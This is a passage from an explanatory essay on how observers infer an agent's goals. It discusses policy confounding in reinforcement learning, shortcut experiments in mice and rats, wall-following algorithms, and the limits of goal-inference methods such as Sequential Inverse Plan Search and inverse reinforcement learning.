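The "do" comes from causal inference and means setting a variable by intervention. An agent that reaches the green end by its usual policy has seen the green signal, but an agent that someone places there could have seen either signal. A policy confounds a representation if, for some state and action, predictions of the reward or of what comes next differ between these two cases.

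Suau and colleagues prove that a π-Markov representation is confounded whenever it uses fewer variables than the smallest Markov one. If observing and intervening always gave the same predictions, the representation would work in every state, including those the policy never visits. It would then be Markov with fewer variables than the minimum, which is a contradiction.

This can happen even when the agent's policy is optimal. Its two paths are both as short as possible, and while it stays on them, it can ignore the signal without taking extra steps. Other optimal policies would not have this effect, for instance those whose paths for the two signals overlap. But efficient behaviour in training can't show that the agent keeps track of its goal, because an agent that has stopped doing so can behave just as efficiently.

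In Langosco and colleagues' coin game, the designers built a misleading correlation into the training levels. In the T-maze, the agent itself creates a misleading correlation between the upper path and the green signal, so an experimenter could not find it by inspecting the training maze.

### What removing an obstacle would miss

Suau and colleagues did not run a removed-obstacle test, so what follows is an inference from their results. Suppose the upper path sometimes had a barrier on it during training, and the agent learned to step around it and rejoin the path. An experimenter now shows the green signal and removes the barrier, and the agent goes straight to the green end. It passes the test because removing the barrier leaves it on a path where location still predicts the signal.

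The agent's first move was towards the end the signal picked out, and a purple signal would have sent it the other way. But by the time the agent chooses an end, its choice depends on where it is. The pass is therefore a false positive for goal pursuit, since it might lead an observer to conclude that the agent kept pursuing the signalled end.

Swapping the remembered signal tests this more directly because it changes which end is correct. An agent still pursuing the signalled end should change course, but late in training, the network's choices after the first move hardly changed.

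Over a whole run on its usual paths, the agent's destination does depend on the signal, so it would be too harsh to say that the agent has no goal at all. Someone who boards the right train can forget where she is going and still get there, as long as nobody moves her to another train. Relying on the route in this way is sensible for an agent with limited memory.

Ice exposes the dependence because it can move the agent to a location that doesn't match the signal. An observer who assumes efficient action and doesn't know what the signal was could still misread the agent's goal. If she saw the agent slip onto the lower path and go directly to the purple end, she would probably infer that purple had been its goal all along.

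A changed constraint can also move an agent off its usual path without anyone pushing it. Suau and colleagues imagine an office robot that has learned to fetch coffee and to make photocopies. The shortest way to the coffee machine is along a corridor, and a longer way goes through the printer room. When the corridor is blocked, the robot takes the longer way, as it should to fetch coffee efficiently, but it comes back with a photocopy because in training it had only been in the printer room to make copies.

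If the experimenter had removed a chair from the corridor instead, the robot would have driven straight on and fetched the coffee. Even with the corridor blocked, an experimenter who recorded only the route would have judged that the robot passed the test.

### Displacing the agent

These cases suggest another test, moving the agent off its usual path to see whether it still reaches its goal. The new position should be one the agent could have reached in the original environment. Otherwise, a failure might only show that it can't cope with something new. The ice in Suau and colleagues' maze changes how the maze works, but it has the same effect as forcing the agent to move down twice or up twice, which it could have done without the ice.

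Their Key2Door environment needs no such change. The agent has to collect a key near the beginning of a corridor and open a door at the end. It can't see whether it has the key, so it has to remember. During training it always starts near the key, and it always has the key by the time it approaches the door. When the researchers started PPO agents beside the door without the key, the agents did badly, as we would expect if they had learned to treat being near the door as having the key.

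Policy confounding can also occur when an agent doesn't need memory. In a third environment, Diversion, the agent moved through a grid with seven columns and two rows, and it could observe both its column and its row, which was all the information it needed. Because the best route stayed in the top row, the agent could ignore which row it was in. When a diversion sign forced it into the bottom row, its performance fell.

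The failure in Diversion is harder to interpret than the one in the T-maze because the trained agent normally never visits the bottom row, so its network might handle that row badly for some other reason. In the T-maze, the agent is well trained on both paths, and only the combination of path and signal is unusual.

Suau and colleagues also describe, but did not train, an agent that can see a clock. If it always starts in the same place and makes the same moves, its location depends only on the time, so it could choose every move by the clock and ignore where it is. Holding such an agent still for a single step might expose the problem without moving it elsewhere, because every later move would come one step too early for its position.

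The T-maze, Key2Door and Diversion were all built to produce policy confounding, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common it is in more realistic settings. They do point to earlier signs of it. For example, Song and colleagues (2020) found that agents could use a game's timer or background clouds as cues for what to do next.

### Making the paths less regular

Suau and colleagues suggest only partial remedies. All of them expose the agent to a wider range of paths during training, so that location predicts the signal less well.

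One remedy is to learn from old experience as well as new. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a form of Q-learning that estimates action values with a neural network and trains on a store of past steps. Because earlier versions of the policy produced many of those steps, the store contains paths that the agent no longer takes. When the store held 100,000 steps, DQN agents performed optimally in both the ordinary and the altered versions of all three environments, which also shows that the altered versions were solvable. When it held only 10,000, the early exploration dropped out of the store and performance on the icy maze fell.

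A learner that keeps a separate table entry for every state, like the Q-learning program at square A, normally avoids the problem because it can't ignore a variable. But a table quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows.

Another remedy is to add randomness. When a random action replaced the PPO agent's choice 20% of the time during training, its performance on the icy maze no longer fell. Making DQN keep exploring on 10% of its steps had a similar effect, even with the small store. Both methods also helped in Diversion, but Suau and colleagues found that neither solved the problem in Key2Door. Random actions can also be dangerous outside a simulator, and too many of them change which policy is best.

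*Leveraging Factored State Representations for Enhanced Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Suau, 2024) includes a more ambitious suggestion in a list of propositions for debate, that agents should intervene in their environments to stress-test what they have learned. This would amount to agents running displacement tests on themselves.

### Giving rare cases more weight

PPO belongs to a family of methods that make an action more or less likely according to a score for its result. The score could be the action's value, Q, which is the reward the agent can expect after taking it. Most versions instead use the advantage, which is Q minus V, the average value of being in that situation. Researchers usually use the advantage because it makes learning less noisy, but Suau (2025) argues in *Breaking Habits* that it also reduces policy confounding.

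Suppose the representation Φ lumps several states together, as location alone lumps together having the key and not having it. For state s and action a, the advantage is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s))

Let p be how often this combination of state and action occurs among all the combinations that Φ can't tell apart by state. Let Q̃ be the average value of the others, weighted by how often they occur. The overall average is then

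V(Φ(s)) = pQ(s, a) + (1 − p)Q̃

and substituting this into the first equation gives

A(s, a) = (1 − p)(Q(s, a) − Q̃)

As a combination becomes more common, 1 − p gets closer to zero and each example of it changes the policy less, while examples of rare combinations keep most of their weight.

Suau works through the numbers for Key2Door. The table shows the scores for moving right on the square beside the door, for an agent that attends only to its location:

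| Moving right | Value, Q | Advantage if the agent makes the best move 50% of the time | Advantage if it does so 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the key | 1 | 0.305 | 0.006 |
| Without the key | 0 | −0.695 | −0.994 |

If the score is Q, every successful trip through the door strengthens the tendency to move right on that square. Trying the door without the key, a rare mistake, scores 0 and leaves the policy unchanged. If the score is the advantage instead, a skilled agent learns a great deal from that mistake and almost nothing from another success.

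The same calculations may explain why random actions didn't help in Key2Door. If a random choice between left and right replaces a fifth of the agent's actions, about one move in ten is wrong. An agent that makes the best move 90% of the time has the key on 99.9% of its visits to that square, so it would still hardly ever reach the door without the key.

Q and the advantage give the same average direction of learning, as Suau acknowledges. They would lead to the same policy if the agent could average over every possible run before each update. In practice they differ because the agent learns from small batches, which may not include the rare case.

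He compared the two scores using PPO and a simpler method, REINFORCE, in the same three environments, with ten training runs for each. PPO agents that learned from the advantage did well in both the ordinary and altered versions, but those that learned from Q did poorly in the altered ones. Larger batches helped the Q agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-maze.

These results seem to conflict with the 2023 experiments, in which PPO used the advantage and still failed. Suau suspects the cause was normalisation, a common step that rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard spread. If nearly all are close to zero, rescaling makes them large again and undoes the benefit. The PPO agents he trained with normalisation in Key2Door again did badly when they started beside the door.

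In the T-maze, the advantage may help partly by keeping the agent's behaviour varied. The Q agents settled on one path for each signal, while the advantage agents kept varying their paths and using the signal throughout. If an agent never settles on a separate path for each signal, its location never becomes a reliable substitute for the signal. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the extra weight on rare cases.

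The theorem also assumes that the program estimates Q at least partly from the rewards of actual runs. If a network estimated Q from the same reduced representation, Q would merge the same states and the result would no longer hold in this form. Suau draws no conclusions about larger or more realistic environments and does not guarantee that an agent trained this way will track what matters, so an experimenter would still have to displace the agent to find out whether it does.

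## Agents that take the new route without planning it

An agent can take a newly opened route without comparing it with others. It may be following a simple rule that happens to lead that way, or it may have used the route before. Both possibilities make it harder to interpret an experiment with frightened mice from the laboratory that studied the vanishing wall.

### Which runway a frightened mouse takes

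In *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, Claudi, Campagner and Branco (2022) built raised mazes in which runways joined a threat platform to a shelter. In one maze, the central runway pointed straight at the shelter but was a dead end, while two side runways of equal length reached it. Mice explored for about ten minutes before the researchers frightened them with a loud sound or a dark circle expanding overhead. Over 61 escapes, 12 mice took a side runway with probability 0.82 and the dead end with probability 0.18. When the central runway did reach the shelter, eight mice took it with probability 0.60 over 47 escapes.

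No obstacle disappeared from a route these mice had practised, so they did not face the removed-obstacle test, although the result looks like a pass. They had explored each layout before they had to flee across it. This may be why they did better than the mice that ran to where the edge of a removed wall had been. Those mice had only wandered as far as the threat zone since the wall was removed.

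Claudi and colleagues think that mice learn the layout quickly as they explore, then use an innate heuristic to choose among the paths. It favours short paths that start roughly in the direction of the shelter.

To separate the effects of length and direction, the researchers first kept the starting angles of two runways equal and lengthened the left one. Mice took the right runway in 49% of escapes when both were the same length, and in 83% when the left one was just over twice as long. In another maze, two equally long runways started at 45 and 90 degrees from the shelter's direction, and mice took the more direct one 69% of the time.

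The researchers looked at each mouse's first escape to separate what mice learn from what they already have. The preferences were about the same as in later escapes, so the mice had not acquired them through trial and error while fleeing. By then, they had made only about four complete trips between the platforms. The mice did learn the layout. When the researchers swapped the long and short sides and let the mice explore again, the share of escapes along the right-hand runway fell from 64% to 32%.

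This evidence doesn't quite support the word "innate", because the mice were at least eight weeks old and could have learned in their home cages that shorter paths get them places sooner.

It is also unclear whether the mice planned. A mouse might compare the remembered lengths of the runways, which would be route planning, or it might look up a value it had stored for each runway while exploring. The open central runway was the shortest and most direct, so a mouse would have taken it even if its only rule was to run towards the shelter unless it knew the way was blocked. But that rule can't explain why mice preferred the shorter of two runways that started at the same angle.

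Simulations gave some support to the idea that the mice planned their routes. Claudi and colleagues made three programs follow the paths that real mice had taken while exploring, then tested whether the programs could reach the shelter. Q-learning never succeeded. Dyna-Q and another model-based program succeeded after more than half of the explorations, taking the shorter side over 94% of the time when they did. The researchers add that a simpler learner might also succeed with some useful built-in knowledge, such as a way of estimating distance from its own movements.

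### A rule that compares no routes

An artificial example shows how an agent could pass without planning. The agent is on a grid, its target is ten squares away along the same row, and a wall crosses the row halfway between them. The agent walks along the row towards the target. If it touches a wall, it turns left and keeps the wall on its right until it is back in the row on the far side.

Roboticists call rules like this bug algorithms. *Swarm Bug Algorithms for Path Generation in Unknown Environments* (2023) describes a similar one called Com, after "common sense", in which the robot goes straight to the target when it can and otherwise follows the edge of whatever is in the way.

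Suppose the wall extends three squares on either side of the row. The wall-follower reaches the target in 18 steps. A planner that searches a map for the shortest route also takes 18, because both ends of the wall are equally far away. If an experimenter removes the wall, both agents take 10 steps. The wall-follower immediately takes the straight route, without comparing it with any other. It doesn't detect that the wall is gone, because it responds only to walls it touches.

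Now suppose the wall extends 20 squares to the left of the row but only one to the right. The planner goes round the right-hand end in 14 steps. The wall-follower always turns left, so it takes 52 steps.

*A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation* (2018) gives a limit on the length of such a path. For Bug2, an algorithm that also returns to its original line, the limit is the direct distance plus the perimeters of the obstacles it meets. The long wall is 22 squares by one, so its perimeter is 46 and the limit here is 56 steps. A longer wall would raise the limit, even if the short way round stayed the same.

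Always turning left is only part of the reason a wall-follower is inefficient. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) tested a wall-follower in virtual copies of real houses and told it at each wall whether left or right was better. It always reached its target, but its paths were about 46% as efficient as the shortest ones. A trained network that could sense only its own movement scored 63% on the same measure.

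For the second half of the example, replace "towards the target" with "north-east". This agent, the compass-follower, walks north-east from wherever it starts, goes round any wall in the same way, and returns to its line. It has no information about the target, but each trial ends if it gets there. The table shows how many steps the three agents take:

| | Wall with equal ends | Wall removed | Wall with a long left end | No wall, target moved five squares to the right |
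|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 18 | 10 | 14 | 15 |
| Wall-follower | 18 | 10 | 52 | 15 |
| Compass-follower | 18 | 10 | 52 | Never arrives |

An observer who saw only the first two columns could not tell these agents apart. If she concluded that the wall-follower was trying to reach the target, she would be right, but concluding that it had planned its new route would be a false positive for route planning. The compass-follower was not even pursuing the target, so its pass is a false positive for goal pursuit.

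The compass-follower resembles real trained agents. Langosco and colleagues' coin-game agent kept heading for the right-hand end of the level even when the coin was somewhere else. If a target always lies to the north-east during training, a network that learns to head north-east will score as well as one that learns to head for the target.

Ordinary mazes also make it hard to tell a planner from an agent that heads straight for its target. Pereira and colleagues found that in a maze they had designed by hand, moving closer to the goal in a straight line and following the shortest path usually led to the same choice. So they generated 170,000 random mazes and looked for ones where the two strategies often disagreed. In the mazes they picked, mice mostly followed the shortest path, with a weaker tendency to move toward the goal, so they were not simply heading for it. The researchers leave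 open whether the mice simulate possible routes or rely on stored information about how far apart places are.

### Shortcuts the agent has met before

An agent may also take a shortcut because it has used that route before. In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) varied how often small neural networks encountered a shortcut during training. Each agent had to find an invisible target at the end of a corridor. It could always use the corridor's ordinary entrance, and in some runs it could also go through a gap in the middle. In the other runs a pink wall closed the gap, so an agent could tell the gap was open when the pink wall was missing.

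The probability that the gap was open stayed the same throughout an agent's training. All the agents quickly learned the best route for when it was closed. They differed in what they did when it was open:

| Training runs with the gap open | Use of the open gap by the end of training |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 50% |
| 30% or more | Nearly 100% |

Lack of opportunity can't explain the low figure. Training continued for six million steps after the agents began to succeed, and no run lasted more than 200 steps, so even the agents in the first row had at least about 3,000 runs with the gap open.

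If an experimenter opened the gap as a test, agents from the second row would nearly always pass and those from the first row would fail about half the time, even though they all had the same target, reward and learning method. The difference came from their training, and Liu and Borisyuk expected that the slower agents might catch up with longer training. They did not report results for agents that had never encountered an open gap, the closest match to a removed-obstacle test.

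The researchers did find signs of what they call planning inside the networks. Activity differed depending on whether the agent was approaching the gap or the ordinary entrance, and this difference grew over training even when they fed every agent the same recorded runs. But an agent that had practised both routes and used the pink wall to choose between them might also keep track of which one it was on, so the activity can show where the agent is heading without showing that it compared the routes.

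*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) includes an experiment in which a shortcut appeared only after training, when lava that agents had been avoiding became safe to cross. Agents using three methods meant to encourage exploration learned to get round the lava but did not consistently discover the shortcut across it. The paper attributes this to the old best route still working, an explanation that also fits Dyna-Q's failure in the shortcut maze. It adds that if the agents had explored gradually less, as is common in training, most or all of the methods might have missed the shortcut.

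An agent can follow even perfectly efficient paths from memory. Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, and it memorised the shortest paths there. It succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one.

### Rats and the Sunburst maze

Psychologists have argued about past exposure since 1946, when Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish published their Sunburst maze experiment. Rats learned a winding route to food. The experimenters then blocked that route and added a fan of new paths, one of which led almost directly to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36%) took that path, compared with about 8% expected by chance. Tolman concluded that the rats had a mental map of the area.

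*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviews 47 experiments, the original and its replications. Animals or people chose the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of them. In 32%, they preferred a path right next to the blocked one, as though repeating roughly the move they had learned.

The original result has other possible explanations. The only lamp in the room stood behind the food, so the rats could have been approaching the light, although rats rarely did so in later experiments. They could also have worked out the direction back to the food by adding up their movements on the way out, without a map of the routes. They took three and a half minutes on average to choose, after trying several paths, which makes it less likely that they had worked out which path to take before setting off.

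Dudchenko and Grieves (2013), in *Cognitive maps and spatial inference in animals*, tested the effect of exposure more directly. After 110 training trials, eight rats failed to choose a new shortcut over other new routes. In a later experiment with 11 untrained rats, only those that had already explored the shortcut, without finding any food, took it. The researchers concluded that rats have to learn a shortcut before they can use it. *Navigation outside of the box* similarly reports that rats in tunnel mazes mostly take a shortcut only if they have travelled it before.

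However, an animal that needs exposure to a shortcut before taking it may still be able to plan. Dyna-Q plans, and it missed the shortcut because it had not discovered the gap. The rats had never found food on the shortcut during their earlier visits, so they can't just have been repeating a rewarded trip. They may have learned where the path led and used that knowledge when food made the trip worthwhile. But if an animal has already been exposed to the shortcut, we can't tell from a pass alone whether it worked out the route during the test or had learned it earlier.

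An experimenter can try to rule out the simpler explanations in advance. *Higher-Order Conditioning in the Spatial Domain* sets four conditions for counting a route as new. The animal must take it on a single trial, must not be repeating a rewarded behaviour, must have no cue that marks the goal, and must not be able to find the way only by tracking its own movements.

The last condition would exclude some of the best evidence that animals take new shortcuts. *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice* describes mice that took an unpractised path between two food sites, apparently relying on signals from their own movement. Pretraining had also encouraged the mice to explore the middle of the arena, so some of the ground may have been familiar even if the path was new.

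### Whether a reliable rule is enough for a goal

A defender of the test could reply that an agent can have a goal in the teleological sense without planning, because that sense makes no claim about the agent's mind. The wall-follower reliably heads for the target and changes course if the target moves. On this view, that is enough to count as pursuing a goal, even though the rule it follows is simple.

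But this reply implies that passing the test is not evidence of planning. Someone who knows only that the wall-follower has a goal should not expect it to choose the shorter way round the next wall.

It also gives up efficiency as the standard for having a goal. Under Csibra and Gergely's "if, and only if" condition, the target would explain the wall-follower's path on the open grid but not its 52-step detour round the long wall, although the wall-follower uses the same rule in both. The defender can say that it pursues the target in both cases only by appealing to what it would do if the target moved.

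The reply doesn't work for the compass-follower, which reaches the target just as reliably as long as the target doesn't move. The experimenter removed the wall to find out whether it was trying to reach the target. It wasn't, although we could predict its path well by saying that its goal is to go north-east.

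## A goal-inference program that allows for limited planning

An observer who doesn't expect perfect efficiency can still infer an agent's goals, as long as she has some idea of how the agent goes wrong. The usual approach is to model the agent as making random mistakes. A program called Sequential Inverse Plan Search instead models it as planning only a little way ahead. Neither approach works well when an agent keeps repeating the same detour.

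### Random mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Any method for doing this needs a rule that connects rewards to actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the most common ones, including the noisy choice rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

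The value of an action is the reward the agent could expect if it took that action and then behaved perfectly. β sets how reliably the agent picks the action with the highest value. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always chooses the best action.

When the program is at square A after the wall has opened, the direct step is now worth 1 and the detour is still worth 0.81. If β is 10, the rule gives the detour a probability of 13%, so a single detour could easily be a slip. But the rule treats each choice as independent, so the probability of ten detours in a row is about one in 700 million.

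Lowering β doesn't help much. Even at β = 0, the probability of the detour is only 50%, and the probability of ten detours in a row is one in 1,024. As long as β isn't negative, a worse action is never more likely than a better one.

An observer who trusts this rule will therefore look for a different goal. If she supposes that the squares on the detour carry their own reward, she would expect ten detours. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) likewise warn that repeated suboptimal actions mislead methods that assume random mistakes.

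### Searching a little way ahead

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, attribute an agent's mistakes to its planning instead of its individual actions. Their model agent does a limited amount of searching for a route, then follows the partial plan it has found. It plans again when that plan runs out or it reaches a state the plan doesn't cover.

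The budget is the number of states the agent can examine in one search. The model draws it at random, as if the agent tossed a biased coin after each state and gave up after a set number of failures. In the main tests, each toss succeeded with probability 0.95 and the agent gave up after two failures, which gives an average budget of 38 states.

The search is a randomised version of A*, the shortest-route algorithm. For each state s that it could examine next, it adds the cost of getting there, c(s), to a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal g:

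f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g)

P(examine s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g) / noise)

This rule has the same form as the noisy choice rule, but it governs which states the agent considers rather than which actions it takes. With the noise set to 0.1, the search picks a state with an estimated total cost of 10 over one with a cost of 10.2 about 88% of the time. When the budget runs out, the plan leads to the last state the search picked.

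One unlucky search can therefore produce a bad plan that the agent follows for many steps. Under the noisy choice rule, the agent would have to make a separate mistake at each of those steps.

### Inferring the goal and the plan together

The observer wants to know how probable each goal is, given the agent's moves so far. In principle, she could add up the probabilities of all the plans that might have produced those moves, but there are far too many. Sequential Inverse Plan Search instead uses a sample of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan.

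In the main tests, the program began with ten guesses per goal. After each move, it checks whether each guess includes a next step and, if not, runs the model agent's limited search to extend the plan. This saves a lot of computation, because it never has to plan complete routes to every goal in advance.

The program then compares where each guess puts the agent with where the agent was observed, allowing for small observation errors with a standard deviation of a quarter of a square. A guess that is one square off therefore loses weight by a factor of about 3,000 relative to one that is exactly right. The program estimates each goal's probability as the total weight of the guesses that share that goal.

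If a few guesses hold nearly all the weight, the program copies them and drops the weak ones. It can also revise a guess by replacing its goal with one near the agent, or by replanning from around the point where the guess and the real path diverged. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used these revisions for their examples of badly flawed plans, but left them out of the main accuracy tests because they were slow and hard to tune.

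### A plan that fails

One test environment, Doors, Keys & Gems, is a maze in which the agent wants one of three gems. Each key opens one door and is then used up. In one example, the agent picks up a key and walks past the door to the red gem. It ignores two more keys at the bottom of the maze and uses its only key on the first door in front of the blue gem. It needed the other two keys to get any further, so it can't reach any of the gems.

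When the agent picked up its first key, the program had not yet singled out a gem as the agent's goal. It ruled out the red gem when the agent walked past the door to it, settled on the blue gem when the agent turned towards it, and kept that inference after the agent's plan failed. The agent's rough estimate of distance ignored doors, so a short search would have favoured getting close to the blue gem without revealing that the agent needed more keys.

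Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this with a method based on the noisy choice rule, which calculated the value of every action for each possible goal. This method still gave the red gem the highest probability after the agent had wasted its key. Another method compared the length of the agent's path with the shortest path to each gem. It could not represent a failed plan and eventually gave all three gems equal probability, although it had already ruled out the red one.

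### How well the program did

The researchers used three other environments. In Taxi, a taxi delivers a passenger in a small grid. In Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. In Intrusion Detection, it attacks up to ten computer servers. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the agent's moves:

| | Possible goals | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Noisy choice rule | Noisy choice rule, told which states to expect |
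|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Block Words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary noisy-choice method failed badly in the larger environments mainly because it could not finish calculating the values, so its failure is weak evidence about whether random mistakes are a good model of the agent. The version in the last column concentrated on the states that appeared in the test runs, which a real observer couldn't know in advance. It ranked the true goal first more often than Sequential Inverse Plan Search in all four environments, although it was less confident in three of them.

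The path-length method was also more accurate on most of the inefficient runs, but took up to 30 times as long per step. The main advantages of Sequential Inverse Plan Search are its speed and its handling of failed plans, though plans could not fail in most of the environments. The inefficient runs also favored the program, because the researchers generated them with the same planning model and settings that it assumed.

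In a pilot study, people watched ten runs of Doors, Keys & Gems, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged which gem the agent wanted. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the program's and at 0.51 with those of the better-informed noisy-choice method. The study was small, with eight participants according to the main text and five according to the supplement. The result is evidence about how people infer goals, and people may make the same mistakes as the program.

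The contrast was clearest when the agent turned back. In one run, it seemed to be going for the yellow gem until it went back for a second key, which it needed for the blue one. People and the program soon switched to blue. The noisy-choice method still rated yellow as more likely, because it treated the return trip as random steps that undid earlier ones.

### Kept detours and trained networks

The program's model of limited planning doesn't explain why an agent would keep taking a detour after a wall is removed. Limited search makes a complicated maze harder, but removing a wall usually makes the maze simpler. If the goal is straight ahead on an open floor, a step away from it adds 1 to the distance travelled and 1 to the distance remaining. With the noise at 0.1, the search is about 500 million times as likely to examine a step forwards as a step away, so the model agent would almost always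 go straight.

The agents that kept their detours did so because of something they had stored. The model can't represent this, because it assumes the agent knows the current state of the maze and starts each run without a plan. The model could be extended to include a chance that the agent reuses its plan from the previous run. A single old plan could then explain ten detours in a row, but the observer would have to know she was dealing with this kind of agent.

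Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the program on agents that did not fit its assumptions. When five people solved the puzzles, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in Doors, Keys & Gems and 73% in Block Words. For reinforcement-learning agents that followed the noisy choice rule, the figures were 58% and 82%. They did not test it on a trained neural network, so we can't tell from these results whether it would work on one.

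With the Heist network, the program could make the same mistake as an observer who assumes efficient action, and take the blue key for the final goal. The researchers acknowledge that they don't allow for goals that are only steps towards something else. If the network has a plan, decoding it from the activations might help.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) relaxes another assumption by extending the program to goals that the observer didn't list in advance. In its example, someone is stacking lettered blocks to spell a word. The program uses the visible letters to suggest possible words, then checks whether a rational planner would have stacked the blocks that way. "Pink" becomes unlikely once there is a T on top of the P.

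*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) presents a model that infers what an agent believes as well as what it wants. In the model, the agent follows the noisy choice rule, using the estimated cost of the best plan from where it believes it is. Such a model could account for Dyna-Q's outdated map, but it would work less well for the mice, because they had been back to where the wall used to stand.

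### One detour, several explanations

All these programs build in some idea of how the agent chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann show why they have to. They describe an agent as a pair, a reward function R and a planner p that turns the reward function into a policy π:

p(R) = π

The planner includes any habits, biases and limits the agent has. For any policy and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the same policy. So even an observer who knows exactly what the agent would do in every state can't infer its goal from that alone.

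Their proof uses three artificial pairs that fit any policy. For an agent that keeps a detour, they look like this:

| How the agent chooses | What it finds rewarding |
|---|---|
| Takes the detour whatever the rewards are | Nothing |
| Takes the step with the highest immediate reward | 1 point for each step of the detour, 0 for any other step |
| Takes the step with the lowest immediate reward | −1 point for each step of the detour, 0 for any other step |

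We would normally say that the agent wants to reach the goal but is using an outdated route, and this pair of goal and planning method also fits the same behaviour.

We can't reliably choose between these explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, and a few more lines of code can turn that policy into any of the three artificial pairs, so all three are close to the minimum length. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds very little length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent that wants something from one that wants the opposite and always chooses badly.

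They also argue that a sensible description of a human would be longer than the artificial ones, because human biases are varied and detailed. This part is a conjecture, and it may not hold for a small program in a maze, whose real learning rule might be very short. But in that case the artificial pairs would be about as short as the true one, so we still couldn't identify the true pair by its simplicity.

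The problem is less serious for claims about goal pursuit than for claims about what an agent values. Whether an agent would change course if its target moved is a fact about its policy, so an experimenter can test it without separating the planner from the reward. We do need to separate them to say that a detour is a mistake and not something the agent likes.

People infer each other's goals from behaviour all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share assumptions about what people probably want and how they go wrong, and that we can't have learned these assumptions from observing behaviour alone. They suggest giving programs similar assumptions. If the learner is simulated, we can sometimes get these assumptions by reading its code.

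### What happens if the assumptions are wrong

An assumption about an agent's mistakes is useful only if it is close enough to the truth. Skalse and Abate worked out how close the common assumptions must be for an observer with unlimited data.

The noisy choice rule does fairly well. If the agent's most frequent actions in each state are the best ones, an observer who uses the rule will find a reward function with the right optimal policies, whatever the exact pattern of the agent's mistakes. She can't rely on the rule if the agent's most frequent action in some state isn't the best one.

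In one group of mice, 42% of escapes headed for the old edge, and in another, 65% did. If we treat each group as a single agent choosing between two routes, the rule correctly identifies the direct route as better for the first group, but implies that the second group preferred the edge route.

An observer who assumes that the agent always acts optimally has no such margin. According to Skalse and Abate, that assumption doesn't guarantee the right answer if the agent follows any other model of behaviour. None of the common models guarantees it if the observer is wrong about how actions change the world or how heavily the agent discounts later rewards. Someone who watches Dyna-Q and assumes that its learned model includes the gap therefore has no guarantee of inferring the right goal.

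These results concern guarantees, so an observer can still be right by luck or because the problem is easy. For example, a wrong discount may not matter if she knows that only one transition carries a reward. Skalse and Abate also required exactly the right optimal policies, and expected small errors in the discount or the dynamics to do less damage. However, their follow-up *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) found that for many models of behaviour, even arbitrarily small errors of this kind remove the guarantee of an accurate result.

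### Watching the agent in many mazes

Another reply is to collect more evidence. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the experimenter choose a series of environments and watch the agent in each.

In the paper's example, an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. It might care only about x, or it might also like a square y that lies on the way. Moving the walls can help distinguish these cases. If the agent chooses y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, it must value y. With a discount of 0.8 per step and no other rewards on the way, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ (about 21%) as much as x.

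An experimenter who can change the effects of actions at will can measure the reward of every state. She first has the agent choose between pairs of states until she has found the best and the worst. For every other state, she offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. She can test many states at once and halve the remaining uncertainty each time, so measuring 100 states to within 1% of the reward range would take only about 21 experiments.

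Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze, where one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the best standard method's worst estimate of a square's value was still off by more than 5 points. They report that choosing further mazes to rule out as many reward functions as possible was effective. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to narrow down the reward.

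But all of Amin and Singh's results require the agent to act optimally in every new environment. If the agent at square A kept its detour after the wall opened, their method would lead us to infer that the detour carried extra reward. Square B might appear to be worth at least 0.19 points, the difference between the two routes. Testing the agent in more mazes won't necessarily correct this, because it may follow other outdated routes there. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point more generally, that observing a suboptimal agent in many tasks need not reveal what it wants.

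### When the agent's model of the world is unknown

Suppose the observer does know what the agent wants, and that it always makes the best choice according to its own model of the world. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* how well she could then predict its behaviour in a new environment. They assume that the agent's model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training.

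The main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. Doctors want to use it on patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease can make the same predictions about everything that happened in training but different predictions about which treatment is better for these patients. An observer can't tell which model the system has learned, so she can't rule out either choice.

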